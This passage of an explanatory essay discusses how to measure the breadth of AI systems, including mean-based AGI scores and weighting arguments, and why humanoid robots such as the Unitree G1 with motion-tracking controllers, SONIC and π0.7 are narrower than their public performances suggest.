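Another proposal takes its list of abilities from psychology. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models that year on ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each model's overall score is the average of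 its scores out of 100 on these abilities. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 58.

This is much easier than summing over every computable environment. But none of the ten abilities on the list involves moving a body, so a robot that learned to cook would get no credit for the cooking itself.

Developers can also tailor their systems to a fixed list. In a thought experiment by Dhar and colleagues, three engineers build robots to play sports. One assumes that only handball and badminton are relevant, and builds a robot that excels at both but fails at polo. Similarly, a model could improve on ten published tests without getting better at other things.

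Fourati mainly objects that an average hides gaps. GPT-5 scored 58 overall despite a zero for storing long-term memories, because its high scores elsewhere made up for it. He proposes other kinds of mean, which are lower when the scores are uneven.

Suppose an even system scores 50 in each of four domains, and an uneven one scores 90, 90, 10 and 10. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 50 for both. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. This is also 50 for the even system, but it is 30 for the uneven one, because 90 × 90 × 10 × 10 is 810,000 and the fourth root of that is 30.

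Both means belong to a family with one adjustable number, p:

mean = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s stands for the scores. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one.

| Mean | p | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric | 0 | 50 | 30 |
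| Harmonic | −1 | 50 | 18 |
| Lowest score | Towards minus infinity | 50 | 10 |

Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 instead of picking a single value of p. This gives scores of 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5, well below the arithmetic means of 27 and 58.

These figures depend on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001. GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 only because of this replacement. If the replacement were a million times smaller, the same scores would give about 4. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30, its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

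Fourati notes that his figure of 24 for GPT-5 is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, and takes this as support. But his figure combines ten abilities, while the ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles solved, so there is no particular reason for them to match.

Whether we should penalise gaps depends on whether the abilities rely on one another. Fourati argues that they do, since reasoning uses working memory and learning uses long-term memory. This is a good reason to worry about a system that can't store anything new. But a deaf person who scores zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would have an arithmetic mean of 90 and a geometric mean of zero. She can do nearly everything other people can, so a measure of breadth shouldn't give her the same score as a system that can do nothing.

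We could skip the mean and publish the list of scores, which is called a capability profile. The profile shows GPT-5's missing memory and the deaf person's missing hearing as gaps in specific abilities. However, we can't always use it to determine which of two systems is broader.

### The case against a single line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no better formula will solve this problem. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the achievement of goals in environments, and there are very many possible goals and environments. To turn performance on all of them into one number, we would have to sort them into types and decide how much each type matters. They argue that any way of doing either would be arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 under one model, but it would score very differently under another that is about equally plausible.

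Each of the four measures requires a choice. Legg and Hutter have to choose a programming language, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues a measure of difficulty, and Chollet a scope of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and weighted them equally.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using people as the standard doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because human tasks are a small and peculiar selection. People can't detect electrical fields in water or dodge a softball while hovering in the air. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this doesn't help much, because a correlation found in one species needn't hold for a machine that works quite differently.

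Weights can still have a good basis when we have a particular purpose. Statisticians who calculate the cost of living give more weight to rent than to umbrellas because households spend more on rent. A care home buying a robot could weight each task by the hours its staff spend on it. The score would be useful to the care home, but a warehouse would need different weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they describe general intelligence as "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest".

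They also grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This is consistent with the claim that there is no correct metric, because if every reasonable set of weights puts two systems in the same order, we can rank them without knowing which set is best.

### When the weights matter

Suppose we score a dancing robot and a person in ten domains, one of which is dancing. The robot scores 1 in dancing and 0 in the other nine. The person scores 0.6 in all ten. These scores are invented, as are the others below. We then give each domain a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate a weighted average for each.

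The person's average is 0.6 whatever the weights are. The robot's average equals the weight on dancing, which is 0.1 if all ten domains are weighted equally. The robot would come out ahead only if dancing carried more than 0.6 of the total weight, which is more than the other nine domains combined.

If we drew the ten weights at random, with every possible split equally likely, this would happen about once in 3,800 draws. We could draw the weights in other ways, but this gives some idea of how extreme they would have to be.

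We could also make the robot come out ahead by splitting dancing into waltz, tango, tap and so on, and giving each the same weight as mathematics or cooking. But we would have to split dancing into at least 14 domains and leave the other nine whole. Few people would accept that as a fair list of what there is to do.

As with the child and the chess program, the ranking also depends on the passing score. At 0.5 the person passes in ten domains and the robot in one, but at 0.7 the person passes in none and the robot still passes in one. So people are broader than this robot under nearly every set of weights, but only if people can reach the passing score.

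For other pairs, which system ranks as broader depends on the weights given to the domains. Suppose five of the domains are desk work and five are manual work. An office assistant program scores 0.8 in each desk domain and 0.2 in each manual one. A household robot scores 0.3 in each desk domain and 0.7 in each manual one.

| Total weight on desk work | Office assistant's average | Household robot's average |
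|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The order flips when desk work carries half the weight, and sensible people could choose weights on either side of that point. An accountant might give desk work a weight of 0.6 and a nurse 0.4, and neither would be wrong. A single line would have to put one of these machines ahead of the other, or the two exactly level, and we have no basis in their scores for choosing. The dancing robot would be far behind both on any of the weightings in the table, unless dancing made up most of the weight on manual work.

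## Why does a robot that walks and waves count as narrow?

A humanoid robot that walks across a stage and waves counts as narrow because the program controlling it usually just copies a given movement while keeping the robot from falling over. A person or another program has to choose the movement, and the program that carries it out may have no information about who is watching. The robot looks much broader than a chess program because it has arms and legs and is doing something people do every day.

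The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, is a good example because researchers have published in detail how they train it to move.

### From a recorded wave to a working controller

A robot's *controller* is the program that turns sensor readings and commands into movements. To make a robot wave, engineers use motion-capture equipment to record a person waving, instead of writing out what each joint should do. The person's arms and legs aren't the same length as the robot's, so a program fits the recording to the robot's joints. The result is a *reference motion*, a list of the angle each joint should have at each moment.

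For *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) prepared 12,175 reference motions for the G1, including walking, dancing, gestures and stretching. They trained on 11,151 of them and kept the other 1,024 for testing.

The robot trains in a simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide. A single neural network controls 8,192 simulated copies of the robot, which all practise at the same time. Each copy starts at a random point in one of the motions and has to follow it from there. The attempt ends when the motion ends, or earlier if the body strays too far from it.

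At every step, the simulator calculates a reward, which falls as the tracking error grows. The part of the reward that depends on joint angles is:

reward = exp(−e / σ²)

Here e is the average squared difference between the robot's joint angles and the reference angles, in radians, and σ is 0.3. If every joint is off by the same amount, the formula gives these rewards:

| Error at every joint | Reward |
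|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1 radians (6°) | 0.89 |
| 0.3 radians (17°) | 0.37 |
| 0.6 radians (34°) | 0.02 |

Seven similar terms cover the speed of the joints and the position, orientation and speed of the trunk and limbs. Four penalties discourage stamping, sliding feet, jerky commands and bending a joint too far. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of the same form to teach a humanoid to do cartwheels and jumping spins.

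Amadio and Mingo Hoffman repeated this for 20,000 rounds, with 24 steps per copy in each round. That is nearly 4 billion steps across all the copies, or about two and a half years of movement at the robot's normal pace. The whole run took about 25 hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card usually bought for computer games.

No simulator matches reality exactly, so a network that relied on the details of one simulation might fail on a real floor. To prevent this, engineers vary the conditions during training. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman varied the friction between foot and ground by a factor of four, shifted the torso's centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres in some directions, added errors to the sensor readings and pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Other teams also vary the robot's mass. A network that copes with all these conditions has a good chance of coping with the real robot, even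 if nobody has measured the robot's exact friction and balance. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman ran their network on a real G1 with no further training, and the robot walked, crouched and danced.

Learning only to walk takes much less training. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) spent a quarter of an hour on a single RTX 4090 training the G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1, to walk. They again ran thousands of simulated copies, with pushes, rough ground and varying mass and friction. The controller had to match a commanded speed and rate of turn rather than copy a recording. These commands changed every ten seconds, and one time in five the commanded speed was zero, so that the robot would also learn to stand still.

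The 15 minutes don't include any gestures. Seo and colleagues used four data-centre graphics cards and 16,384 simulated copies of the G1 to train it to imitate recorded movements, including a dance of more than two minutes.

The procedure is now standard enough that *RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its test tasks for AI coding programs.

### What happens during a wave

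Suppose somebody selects a recorded wave and starts Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's controller on a real G1. The following happens 50 times a second:

1. The controller receives the next moment of the reference motion. This is 64 numbers, which give the angle and speed each of the 29 joints should have and how the trunk should move and tilt.
2. It receives the state of the robot's body. This is another 93 numbers, which give the actual angle and speed of each joint, how fast the trunk is turning, which way is down, and the controller's own last output.
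3. The network combines these 157 numbers with a summary of the previous ten steps and outputs 29 numbers, one for each joint.
4. The controller turns each output into a target angle, and the motors pull the joints towards their targets.

For example, suppose the recorded elbow is at 1.20 radians and the robot's elbow is only at 1.10. The network outputs 0.5 for this joint. The controller multiplies that by a fixed scale of 0.439 and adds it to the recorded angle, which gives a target of 1.42. The motor then applies a turning force according to this formula:

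torque = 14.25 × (target − actual angle) − 0.91 × speed

If the elbow is turning at 0.2 radians a second, the torque is about 4.4 newton metres. The formula makes the motor behave like a rather soft spring, so the arm sags under its own weight. To bring the elbow close to the recorded angle, the network has to set a target beyond it.

A three-second wave takes 150 of these cycles. The legs need corrections too, because raising an arm shifts the robot's weight. The summary of the previous ten cycles helps with these corrections. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman removed it, errors in the trunk's position and orientation rose by 38 to 50 per cent. But ten cycles last only a fifth of a second, so the controller has no record of a wave it made a minute ago.

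All 157 of the controller's inputs describe either the robot's body or the recording. The robot may well have cameras, but their images don't reach the controller, and none of the inputs represents a person. If the person in front of the robot walks away halfway through the wave, the inputs stay the same and the robot keeps waving.

When people wave, they have usually recognised somebody, judged that she can see them and decided to greet her. The controller does none of this. It is very good at moving the arm and keeping the robot upright, but this is still a single task.

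The robot can also appear to handle objects in this way. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman had a G1 crouch with a 1.5-kilogram box between its hands and stand up while lifting it. They point out that the controller had no information about the box and couldn't change its plan. If the box had slipped out, the robot would presumably have continued the same motion without it.

Even a small change in the task can require new training. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman hung weights from the robot's hand while its arm held a fixed pose. With 4 kilograms, the elbow moved by 15.5° under the ordinary controller, but by only 6.6° under a controller trained with random forces on the robot's hands. In simulation, the two controllers followed movements about equally well when the hands were empty. Each controller had only one run with the weight, so the exact figures may vary, but the result suggests that a controller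 can copy an arm movement accurately and still be poor at holding a shopping bag.

### Shoves and a soft mattress

The controller can cope with some conditions that aren't in the recording. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman pushed and dragged the G1 by hand while it was copying movements, and it kept or recovered its balance. They also stood it on a soft mattress, although it had never trained on soft ground. The robot could still crouch and make lifting movements as long as both feet stayed down, but they thought it would need special training to walk steadily there. They don't report how often it succeeded in either test.

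The shoves are weak evidence of breadth, because the simulated robots were pushed throughout their training. The developers didn't know exactly when or how hard somebody would push the real robot, but they had prepared it for pushes, so coping with them is local generalisation on Chollet's ladder. The mattress is better evidence, since nobody had prepared the controller for soft ground. But the task was the same as before, and the controller could do only part of it.

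The 1,024 movements kept for testing are a similar case. In simulation, the controller completed all of them without a fall, and the robot's torso, knees, ankles, elbows and wrists were on average 4.4 centimetres from their target positions. These movements were new, but they came from the same collections as the training movements and sometimes from the same people. Chollet's next level, broad generalisation, would require something like making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

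### One controller for thousands of movements

A controller that copies any movement is broader than one that can only wave. The clearest example is SONIC, which Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained at the chip company Nvidia. They started with about 700 hours of recorded human movement and removed stair climbing, sitting and other movements that the G1 robot couldn't carry out. That left 611 hours covering 8,447 kinds of movement. Training took a week on 128 graphics processors.

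Luo and colleagues then tested SONIC in simulation on 182 kinds of movement that were not in its training data. The largest version followed 99.6 per cent of the recordings. An attempt failed if the height of the robot's trunk, hands or feet was more than 25 centimetres off, so the robot could drift sideways and still pass. On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements.

SONIC even did better than OpenHomie, a controller designed for walking at a commanded speed, at that same task. Luo and colleagues tested both at speeds of up to 5 metres a second, and SONIC stayed up in 197 of 200 runs while OpenHomie stayed up in 86. OpenHomie had most of its trouble above about 2 metres a second, so this doesn't show that it was worse at an ordinary walking pace. Luo and colleagues conclude that practice at many movements helped SONIC more than specialisation helped OpenHomie. This would be a case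 of transfer, though the two systems also differed in other ways, such as the data they learned from.

SONIC can do thousands of tasks if we count each kind of movement as a task, but they all belong to one domain, moving a body in a prescribed way. Its inputs are a movement to copy and the state of the robot's body, so it can copy the movements of somebody sweeping a floor but can't detect whether the robot is holding a broom or whether there is any dirt on the floor. SONIC is considerably broader than a controller for one dance and much narrower than a person.

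Engineers can add another program to choose the movements. *UniAct* (2025) describes a language model that turns instructions or music into reference motions for a controller of this kind. Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to a model that takes in camera images and instructions, and the robot could then pick up objects. The combined machine is broader than SONIC alone, but much of the extra breadth comes from the added model.

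### Difficulty and breadth

A robot can master a hard problem without having fairly general abilities. Walking on two legs is one such problem, and engineers worked on it for decades.

This confuses difficulty with breadth. A task can be very hard and still be only one task, as Go was for AlphaGo.

We are also poor judges of what is difficult for a machine. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers could do well on intelligence tests but struggled with things that small children find easy. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, gives chess and route planning as examples of tasks that seem hard but are easy for machines. Its examples of the opposite include picking up a chess piece and making a peanut butter sandwich.

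Among physical tasks too, the ones that impress us are often easier for a robot. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many robots that could do backflips still had trouble climbing stairs or fetching a glass of water. If learning a backflip required a general ability to control a body and deal with the world, we would expect those robots to be able to do these everyday tasks as well.

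Backflips suit the training method described above. A recording specifies the correct position at every moment, so the reward is easy to calculate, and a robot on a hard floor is fairly easy to simulate. As the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when a robot picks them up, and the robot has to deal with each response. (The next section discusses robots that handle objects on instruction.)

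### What humanoids did in public in 2026

In February 2026, Unitree's robots performed martial arts with human dancers at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing. They did spins, jumps and backflips in time with the dancers. Understanding AI reports that nobody was steering them by remote control. At the 2025 show, robots had walked stiffly across the stage and waved handkerchiefs.

In August, Beijing held the second World Humanoid Robot Games. On the first day, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Three days later another run took 8.86 seconds, according to CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*. The next day, the final was won in 8.64 seconds, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as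 sparks fly* (2026).

The winner in 2025 had taken 21.50 seconds, so the best time at this one task fell by 60 per cent in a year. In Yicai Global's *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says*, an executive at the robot maker AgiBot had predicted rapid gains once manufacturers optimised their robots for a specific activity such as running. Some of this work was mechanical. The Indian Express reports that the company Honor lengthened the legs of its robot Lightning by 10 centimetres before the Games.

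Several sprinters, including the champion, failed to stop in time and crashed into the padded barrier behind the finish line, and Lightning was carried from its heat on a stretcher. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering, told CNA that the speed was a significant milestone, but that it was more important, and harder, for robots to stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

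Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a robot from Lightning's maker won a half-marathon in April in "autonomous navigation mode". The robot had to find its way along the course as well as stay upright. This makes it somewhat broader than a robot that only runs straight ahead, but both tasks are part of running a race.

The Games as a whole covered much more than this, with 51 events that included boxing, football, table tennis and household tasks. But 666 teams brought 2,056 robots, so someone who watched humanoids run, box and play table tennis may well have seen three different machines, each with a controller for its own event. We therefore can't attribute the variety of the Games to any single robot.

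### Why onlookers overrate these robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains this kind of mistake by distinguishing performance, which is what a person or machine does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is the wider ability we infer from it. We are good at making this inference about people, but it often fails when we apply it to machines.

Suppose a woman performs in the Unitree show. To learn the routine, she had to follow a teacher and remember the steps. During the show she has to keep clear of the other dancers, and she can step around one who falls. Almost anybody who can do all this can also climb stairs, pour a glass of water and give directions to the station. We know this because we have met many people, and their abilities tend to occur together.

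A robot can dance without these other abilities. It received the routine as a list of joint angles, so it didn't have to understand a teacher. It learned to balance by following movements in simulation, so it didn't need to be able to pour water. Although it dances as well as the woman, its dancing is much weaker evidence of other abilities.

Experts can make this mistake too. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are bad at judging what is impressive in robotics. A robot may do acrobatics that few people could match, yet have great difficulty picking up a can of Coke. Brooks is particularly doubtful about robots' hands, and argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids won't become dexterous, however much money investors spend on training them. That forecast could be wrong, but a robot's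 ability to do a backflip wouldn't refute it.

Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. Hindustan Times explains that robots learn fastest where a simulation is close to reality, and then perform like a gymnast doing a practised routine blindfolded. This works until an unexpected kerb, wall or small child is in the way. The comparison fits the G1's controller well because the controller can sense the robot's joints and balance but can't see, though a gymnast could take off the blindfold.

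If engineers add kerbs to the simulation, the robot may learn to step over them. That makes it more robust, but only against a hazard its makers have thought of, and it could next meet one they haven't, such as a wet floor or a dog.

We can test how broad a robot's intelligence is by changing the situation and seeing whether the robot adapts sensibly. We could put a chair in the middle of the stage, or have the person it is waving at hold out a hand to shake. Watching the robot perform flawlessly on an empty stage gives us little idea of how it would respond to either change.

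### When a person is at the controls

A robot may also look broad because a person is controlling it remotely, which is called *teleoperation*. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots mixed with guests at a company event and served them drinks. Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly steering them. NDTV reports that a person off to the side was controlling Neo, a household robot that the company 1X launched in October 2025 as ready for consumers.

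Many humanoid robots seem to rely on human control or narrowly defined tasks. Chris Matthieu, whose company makes cameras for robots, told a reporter at a Boston trade fair that most humanoids on view either have a human operator or follow very specific paths and chores. He was giving his impression and had not counted them. The Beijing Games also allowed some human control. According to SBS, a technology partner of the Games said that a little over 40 per cent of the events required robots to be fully autonomous.

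During a teleoperated show, the operator understands what a guest says, recognises the bottle and decides what to do if a glass tips over. The broad intelligence belongs to her, just as Amazon Mechanical Turk's belongs to the people who do the jobs. She could switch from serving drinks to folding towels without any change to the robot's software.

An engineer can still learn about the robot's body from such a show. If an operator can pour a drink with the robot, its hands and joints are good enough for pouring drinks, and any remaining obstacle is in the software. But a viewer who believes the robot is acting on its own will credit the software with the operator's abilities.

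### What buyers use humanoids for

Most humanoids on the market still seem to be for performing, collecting data or research, although estimates differ. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Over 60 per cent were for entertainment and performance or for research and data production, in which engineers record robots carrying out tasks and use the recordings as training material. Another 19 per cent went to service and guidance, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing and logistics.

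For 2025, IDC (2026) put the share for performances, education, data collection and guided tours at more than 85 per cent. The two companies use different categories, so we can't subtract one figure from the other to measure the change. But Counterpoint Research also found that the share for entertainment, data and research had fallen slightly.

Another market research firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimates that more than 70 per cent of shipments in the same six months were for industrial and commercial use, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). If the categories meant the same thing, the two firms' estimates would add up to more than 100 per cent. "Commercial" may cover more than it seems to. Counterpoint Research mentions that companies in China rent out one of AgiBot's models for shows, and a robot that a business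 rents out to dance could count as either entertainment or commercial.

Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology, calls most humanoids "performative rather than functional" in an interview in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). She says they depend on highly structured surroundings and fall short in messy, unpredictable ones. Her description fits what we know about controllers that only follow recorded movements.

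However, shipment figures are only indirect evidence of breadth. A laboratory might buy a humanoid to develop a much broader controller, and a factory might use one for a single repetitive job. Chan notes that many factories already have robotic arms that repeat one function. A humanoid that replaced one of these arms would be useful, but it could be just as narrow.

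## How much broader are robots trained on many tasks?

A robot trained on many tasks can be much broader than one that only copies movements. A single neural network called π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, can fold laundry, make espresso, peel vegetables and change a bin bag. It can also do some simple tasks that nobody trained it to do, but it succeeds at those less often. The network is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements.

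### From an instruction to a movement

To build such a model, engineers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on a huge number of pictures and texts. It can recognise a vegetable peeler in a photograph and describe how people use one, but it can't move a robot's arm. The engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Many of these come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images and the position of every joint.

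Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About 4 billion of them come from Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. Another 860 million belong to a smaller network called the action expert, which produces the movements. Suppose somebody asks the robot to peel vegetables:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. It also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints.
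2. It receives the task in words ("peel vegetables") and usually the next step ("pick up the peeler"). A person or a second model supplies the step.
3. The action expert starts with random numbers for the next 50 commands to the joints. It corrects them in five rounds, using what the larger network has extracted from the images and words.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then replaces the rest with a new set.

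Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a set covers one second, but the robot switches to a new set every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If the peeler slips, the next images show it in its new position, and the model can change the movement, which the G1's controller couldn't do.

During training, the model learns to give a high probability to the movements in the recordings. Roughly, training maximises the average of this quantity:

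log π(actions | images and joint positions, prompt)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded actions, given everything to the right of the bar. There is often more than one good movement. If half the operators reached around the left of a mug and half around the right, a model that learned the average would drive the arm straight into the mug. Starting from random numbers lets the action expert produce a movement around one side or the other.

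A similar problem arises when some recordings are clumsy. Ai and colleagues label each recording with the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When they run the model, they always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fairly short attempt. They can also give the model a picture, generated by a separate image model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

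These labels make poor recordings useful. Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry. They used the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings, or all of them, and trained one model with labels and one without on each set. The models with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas adding the worse recordings could make a model without labels worse.

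### Why practice at many tasks might help

π0.7 learned from a very mixed collection of data. It includes demonstrations on many robots, with one arm or two, on wheels or fixed in place, in laboratories and in people's homes. Ai and colleagues added attempts by earlier models, including failures, as well as public robot datasets, videos that people filmed from their own point of view, and pictures and text from the web. They don't give the total amount, so we can't work out how efficiently the model learned, as Chollet's measure would require.

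Many household tasks apply the same few actions to different things. With 20 actions, such as opening and wiping, and 50 objects, there are 1,000 combinations, though some make no sense. A network that learned each combination from scratch would need recordings of them all. If it learned the actions and the objects separately, it might need only a small fraction of those recordings, much as Beth could use her map instead of memorising 190 routes. Ai and colleagues call this *compositional generalisation*.

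Recordings from different robots could help in a similar way. When several robots lay a table, their joints move differently but the plates end up in the same places, so the network can learn where plates go as well as how one particular arm moves.

To test whether variety matters, Ai and colleagues trained two versions of the model, each on four-fifths of the data. One version left out the fifth with the greatest variety of tasks, and the other left out a random fifth. The version trained without the most varied fifth did much worse on short tasks that were new to it.

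This breadth doesn't seem to have made π0.7 much less skilled. It made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes about as reliably as earlier models that the company had specialised for each job, and it completed more boxes per hour than the specialist did. MuZero, by contrast, seems to have needed a separate trained copy for each game. But π0.7 still depended to some extent on narrow models, because it learned partly from recordings of the specialists, and a version trained without any recordings of earlier models' attempts did worse on all these jobs.

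### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose a robot has learned to fold T-shirts in a laboratory. We could give it a dress shirt (a new object), move it to someone's bedroom (a new room), run the same network on longer, heavier arms (a new body), or ask it to wipe a pair of headphones (a new task). A robot that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

Most demonstrations include none of these tests. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed what robots could do in factories, homes and streets as of February 2026. They found that most demonstrations used robots specially trained for one task in one setting, and they recommend not assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does.

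### New objects

In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI saw a Galbot robot at work in a pharmaceutical warehouse in China. It took boxes off a shelf one at a time and put them in a chute for delivery workers. Each item took about 40 seconds, although Galbot said its newer robots were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse added a product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up.

A new employee could pick up an unfamiliar box of tablets without training. The room, the robot and the task stayed the same, so the unfamiliar box was about as small a change as a robot could face at work.

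Other warehouse robots do much better. Rivière and Denain report that robots can reliably pick thousands of types of object, partly because the warehouse is stable and the task is simple. Amazon's Vulcan handles books, bottles and bags of sweets, and requests human help in the rare cases when it can't pick an item. Galbot's robot is therefore a poor guide to what every picking robot can do, but it shows that a company can put a robot to work without solving even this problem.

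New objects are harder when the robot has to do something more precise than pick them up. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot using a key in a lockbox and in a door. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. They found no demonstration with other locks.

### New rooms and unusual instructions

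Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, they gave it three to six instructions in a row, for tasks such as putting things away, using furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed a considerably larger share of the instructions than the company's two previous models. Before π0.7 came out, Rivière and Denain had judged that the company's models could fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes.

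A robot can seem to follow instructions when it is only doing what usually happens in that setting. If every recording of a messy table ends with the plates in the washing-up bin, a model may put plates there regardless of the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested for this by asking robots to put plates in the rubbish and rubbish in the washing-up bin. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, so its actions depended on the words as well as the scene. When asked to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the task in its training, it needed the generated pictures to succeed.

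It was also better than the earlier models at following indirect instructions, such as one to pick up the object used to eat soup. The robot has to identify the spoon from its use, which takes the sort of knowledge a vision-language model gets from the web.

This is good evidence that π0.7 can work in new kitchens and bedrooms. But six rooms are a small sample, and the company ran the tests itself. Rivière and Denain also list changes within a home that remained unsolved in February, including unfamiliar appliance controls and food dried onto a plate.

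### A new body

π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e arms in 80 per cent of attempts, although nobody at Physical Intelligence had recorded a pair of UR5e arms folding laundry. The UR5e is an industrial arm, much longer and heavier than the arms the company used for most of its laundry recordings. The shirt started flat on the table, and generated pictures helped the model.

Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots. They were used to the smaller arms but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and completed 90.9 per cent of the task on average, compared with 85.6 per cent for π0.7.

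No whole number of successes out of 30 comes to 80.6 per cent, so one of these figures must be slightly off. With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The operators were also controlling an awkward machine, so we can't tell from this result how π0.7 compares with people who fold shirts by hand.

It is still a clear case of transfer. On the smaller arms, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. π0.7 instead brought the UR5e's gripper straight down, which suits the larger arms better. The model couldn't have learned this just by copying the shirt recordings.

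However, the model had already trained on folding shirts with other robots and on other tasks with the UR5e, such as putting a small bag into a backpack, so only the combination was new. Folding a shirt with a robot absent from the training data would be a harder test.

### A new task

When asked, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 could scoop rice into a rice cooker, wipe headphones and spin a desk fan, although the company had not collected recordings of robots doing any of these tasks. Its success rate was generally between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, but often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks.

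These tasks take only a few actions. The best-known test of a longer one is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which means opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the robot made a few false starts and then did only part of the task when it had just the overall instruction. When a person coached it in words, one step at a time, it could load the fryer.

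The coach decided what the robot should do and in what order, but didn't steer its arms. The coached result is therefore evidence that π0.7 can turn unfamiliar instructions into suitable movements, but not that it can work out how to use an air fryer. The team later used the coached sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. The robot then did about as well without the person, but by that stage the system had been trained on this particular task.

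It is also unclear how new the task was. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and a relevant clip in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company considers these quite different from the test. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the arm in the DROID clip opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The test used a different robot and a sweet potato instead of a bottle, so the model still had to generalise, but it had an example of almost the whole sequence.

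Ai and colleagues admit that with so much training data it is hard to say which tasks are truly new. They argue that compositional generalisation means recombining familiar skills, and that the practical benefit is similar whether or not a task is truly new. This is reasonable if a user's tasks resemble something in the data, but less reassuring if we want to predict how the model will do on a task with no close precedent.

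π0.7's espresso-making doesn't pass Wozniak's coffee test, because making espresso was one of its training tasks.

### Holson's household tasks

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set a test that robot companies had not designed. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* lists 15 household tasks and offers a medal to the first robot to do each one. The robot has to work on its own in an uncut video at normal speed, and it may take up to ten times as long as Holson did. Physical Intelligence had demonstrated the tasks in bold by 22 December, about three and a half months later.

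| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
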